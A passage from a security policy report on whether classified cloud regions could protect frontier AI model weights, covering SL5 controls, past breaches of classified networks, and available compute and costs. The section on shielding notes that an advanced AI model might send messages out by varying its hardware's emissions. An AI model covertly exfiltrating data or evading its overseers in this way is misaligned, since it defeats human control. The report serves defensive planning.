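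How restrictive such a limit is depends on the work. Five percent of 2 terabytes a year averages about 25 kilobits a second, or roughly 500 words of plain English text every second. A small research group could probably manage with that, but a developer running thousands of AI agents would quickly use it up. The drafters suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, summarising results inside the enclave, or sending out only an experiment plan for less capable models to carry out.

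A provider could not impose such a limit on a whole region, because the region's government customers move large amounts of data. It would have to apply the limit only to the developer's machines.

### Controlling code, chips and people

Only approved code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside the enclave. Researchers can't use interactive coding environments there, which run each command as it is entered, but they can work more freely on the rest of the SL5 network. SP 800-53 already has a control for approved software, and the draft extends it to the individual operations that run on an AI chip. Even approved operations might leak weights if an attacker combined them in the right order. The draft suggests either having the chip check the order of tasks or merging operations into larger blocks that engineers have verified as a unit.

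An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs models, normally takes instructions from an ordinary computer called its host. The draft requires accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host:

1. Before it receives any data, the accelerator proves its identity and shows that it is running authorised firmware, its built-in software.
2. The data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator shuts the host out of the relevant memory before decrypting it.
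3. The accelerator encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators.
4. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

This matters especially in a cloud, where the provider's staff run the hosts. The security company Irregular describes the aim as a service in which no party has to trust another with its confidential information.

Existing products provide some of this protection. NVIDIA says its confidential containers encrypt memory so that the host cannot read the weights while a model runs, and withhold the model's keys until the system has checked its software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish designs in which the accelerator has its own protection from designs that extend protection to it from a secure area of the host's processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and commercial designs do not try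 to stop physical attacks. Chip makers have to add the missing features before they finish a design, and the drafters don't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. A developer would face the same problem in its own building.

The draft limits what any one person can do. Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five grades of private vetting. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in any area that holds protected systems, and vendors need a constant escort. A security clearance helps decide whom to admit but does not stop an admitted person from acting alone. RAND is stricter about physical access in one respect, because at SL4 even two people together should not be able to reach the equipment without further approval.

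The draft calls for shielding around the whole secure area, as in a SCIF, and a second layer around each rack that processes protected weights, to prevent eavesdropping on stray signals. The second layer is included partly because an advanced AI model might send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. The draft requires rack shielding to weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion, but whether racks need that much is not settled.

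The agenda for a July workshop run by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists a talk on "AI705", which adds rules for frontier AI data centres to the existing SCIF rules. The speaker came from the SL5 project, so at least some people on that project think an ordinary SCIF is not enough. A provider would find it much easier to add shielded racks to an existing region than to rebuild the walls.

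### Why a region for sharing data lacks some protections

A classified region lets many cleared people in different organisations use the same data and software over government networks. An attacker could start from any machine on those networks, and a developer would have no say in how the machines' owners run them. A developer's enclave would therefore have to treat the rest of the region as an outside network.

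Model weights are also much larger than most classified secrets. A single page can expose a spy, so limiting outbound bandwidth does little to protect ordinary intelligence and would hinder every user. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights is much use to anyone, although it warns that this may change. The designers of classified regions therefore had no reason to adopt a defence that only works for very large files.

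In other respects a classified region is stronger than the draft standard requires:

- Government investigators can consult records that private employers cannot.
- Government bodies and their contractors can use encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency to a higher standard than the draft's minimum.
- Companies contracting for the government can buy some components through the Trusted Foundry programme, which is closed to other private buyers.
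- A government official accredits the region, whereas the drafters ask whether a company's approval of its own site gives any real assurance.

A private developer would find these parts of SL5 the hardest to reproduce. A region combined with an enclave could in principle be better protected than a private site that followed the draft exactly.

### What existing standards leave out

Adding an enclave would not close every gap, because the standards IL6 is based on do not fully address AI hardware. Besides internal traffic and checkpoints, a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation found several other weak points, including the management plane, which consists of the controllers and software that administrators use to start machines, update firmware and schedule work. An intruder who takes over the management plane can spread through a whole cluster. The Foundation recommends that operators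 isolate it and guard it as one of their most sensitive networks.

Detecting and responding to an intruder is also harder in an AI cluster. Monitoring tools that suit an office network may not keep up with the volume of data, and shutting down suspect machines wastes expensive computing time. Operators lack common terms for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to plan a response. Buyers have little bargaining power over security because only a few companies make the key hardware.

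The survey covers training sites with a single owner and a single user, so it may miss problems that arise when several customers share a region. However, its findings on eavesdropping favour the regions. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that data centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals except in classified environments.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers. It finds that storage systems in AI data centres often take in data from outside and may share models with other parties. AI applications also look up information in outside databases while answering questions. A classified region would cut off many of these connections, improving security but removing functions that developers expect.

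The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a related project. Classified regions are strongest on buildings and staff, so the draft says little about their main advantages. A region would also not have to follow the finished guidance, since NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve.

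Another difficulty is that the provider's accreditation would cover only its own service. A developer using a classified region would still have to secure the software it brought in and decide who could use the weights. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, reads the NIST draft as dividing security among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, with most emphasis on the operator.

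Supply chains remain poorly understood at every kind of data centre. The provider of a classified cloud region cannot fully vet its suppliers because some have not yet been identified. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map where AI data centre components come from and discourage purchases from China.

Official standards for securing model weights are still being developed. The NIST workshop included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Until the government adopts one of them, an official can accredit a region for Secret or Top Secret information but not for SL4 or SL5.

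### RAND's design for a secure inference data centre

In August 2026 RAND published a design for a data centre that would run finished models at SL5. Two years earlier it had judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now says builders could construct such a site today with proven technologies. The design is much narrower than a general AI data centre because it supports only inference and omits every nonessential feature.

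The design has three main protections. Engineers divide the site into partitions, so that a break-in at one does not open the others. They join the partitions with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. For example, a request might enter through one diode and the answer leave through another, which would prevent an intruder from holding an ordinary two-way connection. A diode that lets answers out could also let weights out, so RAND wants engineers to formally verify the rules for exchanging data between partitions.

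The site is awkward to use because its software is fixed and its connections and physical access are restricted. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) gives a more detailed idea of what such restrictions could involve. Comer works at RAND, and the presentation probably describes some of the thinking behind the August design. It proposes a custom-built data centre with no networking and few people on site, whose users would accept delays and interruptions. This might suit a government analyst with an urgent question about a dangerous model, but not a research team that changes its code every day.

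Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". This is a serious objection to upgrading a classified region, which is a general-purpose cloud with many controls added. However, they state the conclusion in a single line, without measurements or an example, and do not mention classified regions. A provider might avoid the objection by building a small, separate system inside a region, with its own fixed software and diodes. The provider would then use little of the region beyond its building, guards and cleared staff.

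The claim that such a site can be built now should also be treated with some caution. RAND recommends that interested organisations begin with detailed design and prototypes, which suggests that nobody has yet shown the technologies working together in a full-size data centre, though each may be proven individually.

### Could a region reach SL4?

A classified region could plausibly reach SL4, but not through its standard service. It most easily meets the requirements for FedRAMP High controls, which IL6 already includes, and for a guarded building. The main obstacle is shared hardware. Within a Secret region, software alone may separate federal customers, whereas RAND rules out sharing machines with other organisations even at SL3, and at SL4 wants at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. In 2024, RAND suspected that ordinary cloud services could not meet its SL4 isolation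 rules, but thought "a more boutique service" might.

Such a service would need several other additions:

- a hardware limit on outbound data
- a simple device at the boundary that passes on requests to the model and cannot run other code
- logs that nobody can edit
- regular attempts by the developer's own testers to smuggle the weights out

None of these needs a new building. SL4 calls for confidential computing only "when available", so the shortage of ideal chips does not rule out SL4. Auditing the hardware would be harder, because RAND wants experts to examine the code in every device and considers network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap.

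SL4 also assumes that the developer has a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state hacking groups. Accreditation does not show whether a region has the four independent layers of security that SL4 requires, so the developer would need permission to test the provider's defences. Secret and Top Secret regions are about equally suitable for SL4, since RAND does not require SCIF-grade construction at that level.

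### Could a region reach SL5?

No classified region appears to meet SL5 today. These regions are linked to government networks, which conflicts with the isolation that both versions of SL5 require, and commercial accelerators fall short of the draft standard. The provider could disconnect an enclave from those networks, but neither it nor a developer with a new site could fix the accelerators' shortcomings alone.

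An existing region would give an SL5 project an accredited building and vetted operators, both of which are slow to create. A new site would let engineers leave out general-purpose functions from the start, as RAND's inference design does. The region's head start could decide the choice for a small inference system, because engineers could build the special equipment while the developer used the existing secure space. It would matter less for training, because a large cluster would need many more shielded racks and much more power and cooling, and its software would change too often for a fixed system.

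Top Secret regions are the better starting point for SL5 because RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the TS/SCI rules require. A Secret region meets that requirement only if the provider has gone beyond IL6, as Microsoft did by having its Secret buildings accredited under the SCIF rules.

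## How well classified systems have resisted theft

The case for trusting classified regions depends partly on how well the government has kept its own secrets in similar systems. At least four large failures on classified military and intelligence networks have become public, and official investigators have described most of them in some detail. None happened in a commercial classified cloud region, and there appear to be no public reports of theft from one since the first opened in 2014. The four cases are nonetheless the best public evidence of how people run accredited networks day to day.

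### Four failures on classified networks

In 2008 someone at a US base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. The drive carried a worm, agent.btz, which copied itself between drives and computers. It spread through unclassified and classified systems, starting with a network run by US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency when he revealed the incident two years later. He called it the most significant breach ever of US military computers (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*). In a speech reported by CHDS, a US homeland security centre, Lynn said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

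It is unclear whether any secrets got out. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, interviewed officers from the clean-up who could not say what the worm had taken, if anything, and who doubted that a government had sent it. The military's Secret and Top Secret networks had minimal connections to the public internet, so a worm inside them would have had difficulty sending data out. Isolation therefore probably limited the damage. But the Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove the worm, even though it was simple and came from a family that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month. The Pentagon banned removable drives until February 2010, sped up the installation of better threat detection and created Cyber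 Command.

Edward Snowden, a contractor and systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, copied files from its internal networks between mid-2012 and May 2013. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he used his administrator's access to search colleagues' drives and obtained their credentials by misleading them. The committee said he took more than 1.5 million documents. The Intercept (2016) listed that figure among the committee's more controversial claims, though the Department of Defense Inspector General gives a similar number.

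The NSA responded with 40 security measures, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Inspector General then audited seven measures that dealt with administrators and others with special access. The NSA had carried out two effectively, two partly and three ineffectively. It had not reduced the number of people with special access, or the number allowed to move data on removable media. It had begun to require two people for entry to its machine rooms, a measure also in the draft SL5 standard, but three years after the leak the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

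The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is the strongest case against relying on accreditation. In spring 2016 an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from DevLAN, the network on which a CIA unit developed its cyber weapons. The agency kept too few records to be more exact. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), DevLAN "had been certified and accredited" and met all the agency's requirements at the time. Yet users shared administrator passwords and kept access to old data indefinitely, there were no effective controls on removable media, and nobody monitored what users did. The CIA discovered the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The task force traced many of the weaknesses to the lack of a single officer with the power to make every system secure. It recommended stricter need-to-know access and separate storage for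 such tools.

Jack Teixeira, a junior IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had authorised access to a Top Secret network and posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The official inquiry, as reported by CBS News, found that several members of his unit knew a good deal about what he was doing but did not report it because they feared that security officials might "overreact". It also found that a report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, dismissed a commander and gave the unit's mission to others.

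Insider cases have continued. DiMolfetta's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2026) reports that a Defense Intelligence Agency employee pleaded guilty to trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. The FBI had arranged a dead drop, a hidden place for leaving material, and intercepted the material there. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a contractor with a Top Secret clearance. Prosecutors allege that the contractor repeatedly opened intelligence reports unrelated to the job, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). If so, the system let a cleared user read far more than the work required.

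### Microsoft's failures in unclassified services

Microsoft's best-known government security failures happened in services below the classified level. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyber incidents, explains how in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). When a user logs in, the email service accepts a token that Microsoft has signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key from 2016 and used it to sign their own tokens. That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let them open business and government mailboxes too.

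With the key, the hackers could open almost any mailbox on the service. They broke into 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, through an alert its own staff had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key and, nine months later, still did not know how or when it had happened. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

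The other failure involved Microsoft's own staff. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain the US defence department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department's rules barred foreigners from accessing sensitive data, so Microsoft had the engineers send their commands to "digital escorts", US citizens with clearances, who entered them. Many escorts could not tell whether a command was harmful. One contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, and its team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from China. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data and that it had further safeguards. No attack by this route is publicly known.

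The arrangement covered Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are unclassified. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the report. In December 2025, a new law barred people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the department's cloud systems. ProPublica asked that month about the Pentagon's inquiry into possible harm and got no answer.

Neither failure shows that someone could get into a classified region the same way. A hacker with a forged token cannot reach a classified region's login page from the internet, and cleared US citizens run Microsoft's Secret regions. But two weaknesses may also exist in classified regions.

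A classified service is meant to be a close copy of the commercial one, so a software flaw in one is likely to exist in the other. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted an attack, disclosed in January 2024, in which a foreign state's hackers reached some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. Spies could study such code to look for flaws in the classified copy. They would still need a way into the classified region, perhaps through an insider or a software update that they had tampered with before it entered the region.

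The other concern is the quality of the government's checks. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft gave DISA in February 2025. The plan described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but did not mention that some of those people were foreigners working abroad, and DISA accepted it. Cloud providers choose and pay the assessors who check such plans for the government. A former Microsoft employee described this as paying for the desired outcome, which Kratos, Microsoft's assessor, strongly denies. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of ProPublica's later reporting, FedRAMP officials had deferred to Microsoft despite serious concerns about its products.

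IL6 depends on the same two bodies. DISA's staff may read a plan for a classified region more closely, but outsiders can't check because these plans are not public. A developer should therefore ask to see the plan, and ask who can enter commands and from where. It should ask the same of Amazon and Google, which declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked cloud providers whether they used escorts.

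### Reading an incomplete record

Three of the four main cases involved insiders, but this may partly reflect how thefts become known. Snowden, Teixeira and the CIA employee all either gave material to people who published it or posted it themselves, whereas a foreign intelligence service would keep its theft secret. The CIA's task force admitted that if a state had secretly taken the hacking tools, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and thought the same was true of most data on the agency's specialised systems.

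The government may also know of thefts that it has not disclosed. It kept the 2008 infection secret for two years. The public can read part of the CIA's report only because it became evidence in a court case and Sen. Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department, as his office explains in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

The lack of any known theft from a classified cloud region is weak evidence of safety. If, for illustration, a successful theft by a foreign state had a one in ten chance of ever becoming public, there would be a 90% chance that a single theft stayed secret and about a 59% chance that five thefts all did.

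Successful defence is even harder to see. Lynn wrote in 2010 that outsiders probed US military networks thousands of times a day and scanned them millions of times, but he did not say how many of those attempts were serious or aimed at classified systems. Without that figure, nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate. The known cases also come from a handful of large organisations, and the most recent of the four main cases is several years old.

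Recent breaches give some support to the view that isolation works against remote attackers. In November 2026, hackers broke into an unclassified system used by the CIA and ODNI. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that classified systems were unaffected. Days later, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported an intrusion that could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (ABC News, 2026) described that breach as a minor nuisance that touched nothing classified. Early reassurances deserve some caution, though. In another case, intruders had access to Pentagon personnel records for about nine months before anyone noticed, according to *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months —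 renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Classified networks have been penetrated, but the only publicly known case described here of a foreign state using malware to do so may have yielded nothing. Isolation seems to make remote theft much harder. It does far less to stop people who already have access, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit them. About a decade ago, hackers linked to the Chinese state stole the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances. Those files would help an intelligence service decide whom to approach.

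### Stealing terabytes instead of documents

Model weights differ from the material in these cases in ways that mostly help the defender. Each document that Snowden took was useful by itself, unlike a small part of a model. Agencies also have to let thousands of analysts read intelligence reports, but very few people need to handle weights directly.

Large files are also harder to steal, but only if someone controls how data leaves the system. The CIA's task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the hacking tools. One reason was that the folder took up several terabytes, which "made it harder to export". The folder was also better protected than the rest of the network, so its size may not have been decisive. The task force's upper estimate of the whole theft, 34 terabytes, equals 17 copies of a 2-terabyte model.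 Even the lower estimate, 180 gigabytes, is close to the 200 gigabytes that RAND's cautious rule gives as the effective size of such a model. Either 200 gigabytes or the full 2 terabytes would fit on a portable drive, and limiting network speed does not stop someone from carrying a drive out.

Snowden was a systems administrator, and administrators remain a problem because they need broad access to keep machines running. In a classified region, some of them would work for the cloud provider rather than the developer.

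Slow detection would also harm a developer more than it harms most owners of secrets. A thief who secretly runs a stolen model for a year has it for most of the time it is near the frontier. A WikiLeaks announcement is unlikely to alert the owner, since a state gains nothing by publishing the weights.

### Whether a shared site is a richer target

Putting frontier models beside state secrets gives an attacker two reasons to break into the same place. A foreign service that thinks neither the secrets nor the weights alone would justify a very difficult operation might still attempt one if it could yield both. Strong barriers between the developer's machines and the rest of the region would reduce this effect, because the attacker would need a second operation to cross them.

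The closest published discussion concerns the US national laboratories, one of which, Los Alamos, already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. CSIS argues that such partnerships give attackers more ways in because data moves between organisations with uneven security. As the laboratories strengthen their own defences, attackers also have more reason to target a weaker partner. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach valuable data. CSIS also notes that the laboratories' air-gapped nuclear weapons systems are not immune to attack.

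The developer's offices, its staff's laptops and the commercial data centres where it trained the model would probably all be easier to attack than the classified region holding the model. An attacker might steal an earlier copy of the model from one of these places, or tamper there with software that the developer was about to bring into the region.

CSIS also gives the main reply to the worry about concentration. The US government could mistake an attempt to steal a company's AI secrets from a nuclear laboratory for spying on nuclear systems, and respond much more forcefully than to ordinary commercial theft. A cautious attacker has to weigh that risk. The same would apply in a classified region, where an intruder who wanted only the weights could not easily prove it. CSIS acknowledges that such a misunderstanding could also start a crisis that neither side intended.

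How much this would deter a thief depends on whether the victim notices the theft and can identify who did it. The CIA did not notice its loss for a year. Months after the 2008 worm was discovered, some of the officers who cleaned it up still doubted that a state was behind it, and Lynn would not tell Shachtman whether the United States had retaliated. Intelligence services also routinely spy on one another's classified systems, so a state that already does so may see little extra risk in looking for weights there. The deterrent is probably stronger against sabotage, because an attacker can hide the copying of a file for years but not the destruction of a data centre that also serves the CIA or the armed forces.

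## How much AI computing the regions have and what it costs

Even a very secure region is of little use to a developer if it has no spare chips. Neither the providers nor the agencies they serve publish how many AI accelerators the classified regions contain, but announcements, budget requests and officials' complaints allow rough estimates. The regions can probably already store a frontier model and run it for a modest number of people. In 2026, however, they did not have enough of the newest chips even for the government's own work, so a developer that wanted to do research or training there would have to wait for new buildings.

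### A shortage of new chips

Around 2024, the CIA was already held back by the amount of computing power that large language models need, and it turned to its cloud providers for help. Larry Taxson, who ran the office that helps intelligence agencies buy cloud services, said that plenty of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator, were available through the CIA's cloud contract, C2E. According to Data Center Dynamics, Taxson worried that the agency would press its providers for new capabilities that would then "stay dormant". The CIA had awarded C2E in 2020 to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. These companies compete for each order, so the award itself is little guide to how many chips any agency can use.

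By May 2026 the intelligence agencies were short of advanced chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a secret request for $9 billion to buy them. The CIA, the NSA and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified clouds because those versions needed NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell, which combines accelerators with a host processor and requires liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. In earlier years the agencies had not budgeted enough for buildings that could house it.

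Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. In the meantime, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing sooner. Even with all the money, the agencies would have faced a significant delay, because the providers still had to build suitable data centres and could not quickly convert commercial ones to classified use. A developer in a hurry would be waiting for the same data centres.

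The shortage affected which models the government used. To work around it, the White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the previous generation.

The Pentagon also faced a shortage. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that computing power was "a bottleneck", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Stanley wanted more capacity at every classification level, so his remark does not show how severe the shortage was in the Secret regions.

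### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

Amazon's capacity matters most, because the intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on AWS. In November 2025 Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across the Top Secret, Secret and unclassified GovCloud regions. Amazon said it would break ground in 2026. It would install both NVIDIA hardware and its own Trainium chips, and customers could both train and run models there.

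Amazon did not say how many chips it would buy or how it would divide the power between the three kinds of region. The property news site Bisnow noted that the company had not disclosed details of the construction. When Amazon announced discounts for intelligence agencies in June 2026, it mentioned the $50 billion expansion again but did not report any progress on the buildings.

Power gives a rough estimate of the number of chips. A Grace Blackwell rack holds 72 accelerators and draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator. Cooling and electrical losses bring that to about 2 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 accelerators. The number falls to about 430,000 if newer chips need 3 kilowatts each. It would rise if Amazon relied heavily on chips that draw less power, but each of those would probably do less computing.

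For comparison, CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the leading AI developers, passed 1 gigawatt of power in use in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026). Amazon's whole programme, for every government customer at every level, would add only somewhat more than that.

Amazon will also divide that capacity among its regions, and it has two at each of the three levels. An equal split among all six would give each about 217 megawatts, enough for about 108,000 accelerators, possibly spread over several buildings. But nothing suggests the split will be equal. Amazon could put most of the power into GovCloud, where construction is presumably simpler, and still do everything it has announced.

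The draft SL5 standard requires each weight enclave to stay inside a single facility, so a developer that followed it could not combine spare chips in Virginia and the western United States into one training cluster. The largest accredited building would limit the cluster's size, and Amazon has not said how large that building will be.

The only published chip count for the classified levels comes from a later announcement with NVIDIA. Amazon said the two companies planned to build "AI factories" for the US government with 100,000 GPUs for work at IL6 and above. These would need about 200 megawatts, or 15% of the 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon gave no delivery date and did not say whether the GPUs are part of the $50 billion plan. If they are, most of the remaining power may be for Trainium chips or for unclassified work.

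The same announcement covered 2 million additional NVIDIA GPUs across Amazon's global infrastructure in 2027 and 2028, 20 times as many as in the classified plan. Amazon also expects up to 150,000 AI chips for one project in a Saudi data centre belonging to the local company HUMAIN. Amazon can evidently get that many chips for one customer, so the classified regions are more likely to be limited by accredited space, power and government money than by chip supply.

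Dividing $50 billion by 650,000 accelerators gives about $77,000 each, including a share of the building. At that price, the agencies' $9 billion would pay for roughly 117,000 accelerators and the $800 million for about 10,000. The 117,000 figure is close to the 100,000 GPUs in the NVIDIA plan, but no published source connects the two. If the agencies thought they needed about 100,000 new accelerators to catch up, they probably had far fewer recent ones.

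### Microsoft's older chips

Microsoft has published more about which chips its classified regions use than about how many. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) announced NVIDIA H200 GPUs, from the generation before Blackwell, for both its Secret and Top Secret clouds. Microsoft also said it was expanding GPU capacity in both. Customers rent the chips in sets of eight, and Microsoft says a deployment can grow to "thousands of GPUs". That is the scale the design allows, and Microsoft may have installed many fewer.

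The models on offer are better evidence of working capacity. In January 2026, Microsoft announced OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for its Secret and Top Secret clouds on its *Azure Government* blog, so it had enough accelerators at both levels to run a leading model of the time. In September it announced the newer GPT-5.6 models for Azure Government, its unclassified service, but did not list the classified clouds. A lack of Grace Blackwell chips could explain the difference, but so could the time needed to authorise a new model for classified use.

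The reports of a shortage are also harder to interpret because GPT-5.2 was already available in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud four months before officials complained that they could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT. Perhaps the agencies wanted a later version, or could not easily use Microsoft's cloud because most of their work was on Amazon's. Spare chips at one provider do not necessarily help a customer whose data and contracts are with another, or a developer that has built its software for another provider's machines.

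### Google's installations

Google's capacity is the hardest to estimate because it is spread across separate installations of Google Distributed Cloud, and there are no public figures for their number or size. An installation might be a few racks at a military base or a large room in a Google data centre. Stanley named Google among eight companies that have agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, but such an agreement is not evidence of how many chips Google supplies.

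One possible advantage of this arrangement for a developer is that Google could in principle install a disconnected system in any accredited building with enough power and cooling, whereas a classified region has a fixed amount of accredited space that the provider has to share among its customers. The developer would still have to find the building. An existing one might do for a few racks, but a large training cluster would need a new one, and the project would then resemble the purpose-built sites that Nevo wants.

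### What each job would need

This evidence suggests that the classified regions held thousands or perhaps low tens of thousands of recent accelerators in mid-2026, but this is a guess. The lower end is based on the models already running there, and the upper end on the shortage. The shortage would be hard to explain if the regions had held several hundred thousand recent accelerators, although the complaints concerned only one type. Agencies were already using most of the accelerators the regions had, so a developer could have only the rest.

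How much computing a developer needs depends on what it wants to do. The estimates below assume the 2-terabyte model from earlier sections and 2 kilowatts of power per accelerator.

| Job | Accelerators | Power | Room in existing regions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the weights | None | Negligible | Yes |
| Run one copy | 16 to 24 | Up to 50 kilowatts | Yes |
| Run AI agents for 1,000 researchers | About 10,000 | 20 megawatts | Doubtful |
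| Agents and experiments for 1,000 researchers | About 74,000 | 150 megawatts | Almost certainly not |
| Train a model with 10^27 operations in four months | About 100,000 | 200 megawatts | No |
| Train a model with 10^28 operations in four months | About 1 million | 2 gigawatts | No; exceeds Amazon's whole plan |

Storing the weights takes a few drives in a safe place. A developer might also want to keep training checkpoints, which include extra data for resuming the run and can be around ten times as large as the weights alone. A hundred checkpoints would take about 2 petabytes, which is still a small amount for a cloud provider.

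To run a model, a developer needs enough accelerator memory to hold the weights, with some left over for processing requests. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a set of eight has 1,128 gigabytes. Two sets would hold the example model with 256 gigabytes to spare, and three would leave more room. A version compressed to four bits per parameter would just fit into one set. Microsoft could supply that many chips from what it has already announced, and Amazon presumably could too, since it already runs other companies' models in its Top Secret cloud. The emergency refuge described earlier is therefore practical as far as chips are concerned.

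Demand grows quickly once researchers use the model for their daily work. If 1,000 researchers each keep 100 AI agents busy, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, they generate 5 million tokens a second. If one accelerator can produce 500 tokens a second by handling many requests at once, the developer needs 10,000 of them. Real speeds vary several-fold with the model and the length of the requests, and a developer could cut the number of agents. Even so, the demand is far beyond what the armed forces have reported. Stanley said that military users went through 894 million tokens a day in automated workflows during the Iran war. That is about 10,000 a second, and the researchers in this example would use nearly 500 times as many.

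At 64 each, those researchers would need another 64,000 accelerators for their own experiments. Under the draft SL5 standard, the developer could not move these experiments to a public cloud. In total, the group would take about three-quarters of the 100,000 GPUs that Amazon and NVIDIA plan for all classified customers.

Training takes even more computing power. A Blackwell accelerator can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a common level of precision. In a large cluster, each might achieve 40% of that, or 10^15. A run of 10^27 operations, about twice the outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025, would take 100,000 accelerators 10 million seconds, or 116 days. With 10,000 accelerators, it would take more than three years, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

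A run ten times as large would take 100,000 accelerators three years. All 650,000 in Amazon's plan could finish it in about six months, but only if Amazon put them in one place and gave them all to one developer. No existing or announced classified region seems able to train a model at that scale. A developer might instead move partly trained weights into a region for the last stages of training, which need fewer chips, but most of the training would then happen outside the region.

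### What a chip costs inside a region

Amazon's ceiling of $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners described their commercial Stargate programme as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, which is $50 billion per gigawatt. Secure data centres can't really be cheaper to build than ordinary ones, so the two totals probably cover different things. Amazon designs its own Trainium chips, so it doesn't pay NVIDIA's profit margin on them. It may also have left out equipment that it will add later, and the unclassified part of the plan should cost less to secure than the rest. The $38 billion figure is useful for rough estimates, but it isn't evidence of what classified space costs.

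At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, a 10,000-accelerator system for internal use would cost around $770 million to $1 billion. The 100,000 accelerators for a large training run would cost $7.7 billion to $10 billion. Neither estimate includes the shielded racks, extra guards and other additions that SL5 would require. Both are still consistent with Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a full-scale purpose-built site, because that site would be larger.

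A developer would normally rent this capacity, but AWS's public price list has no comparable prices for its Secret and Top Secret regions. For the less secure GovCloud, AWS has charged roughly a quarter more for common general-purpose servers than in its main Virginia region. That premium is more likely to be a minimum for classified service than a typical figure, because GovCloud has no air gap and does not need a cleared workforce like that of the Top Secret regions. The premium for accelerators may also differ from that for ordinary servers, especially while accelerators are scarce.

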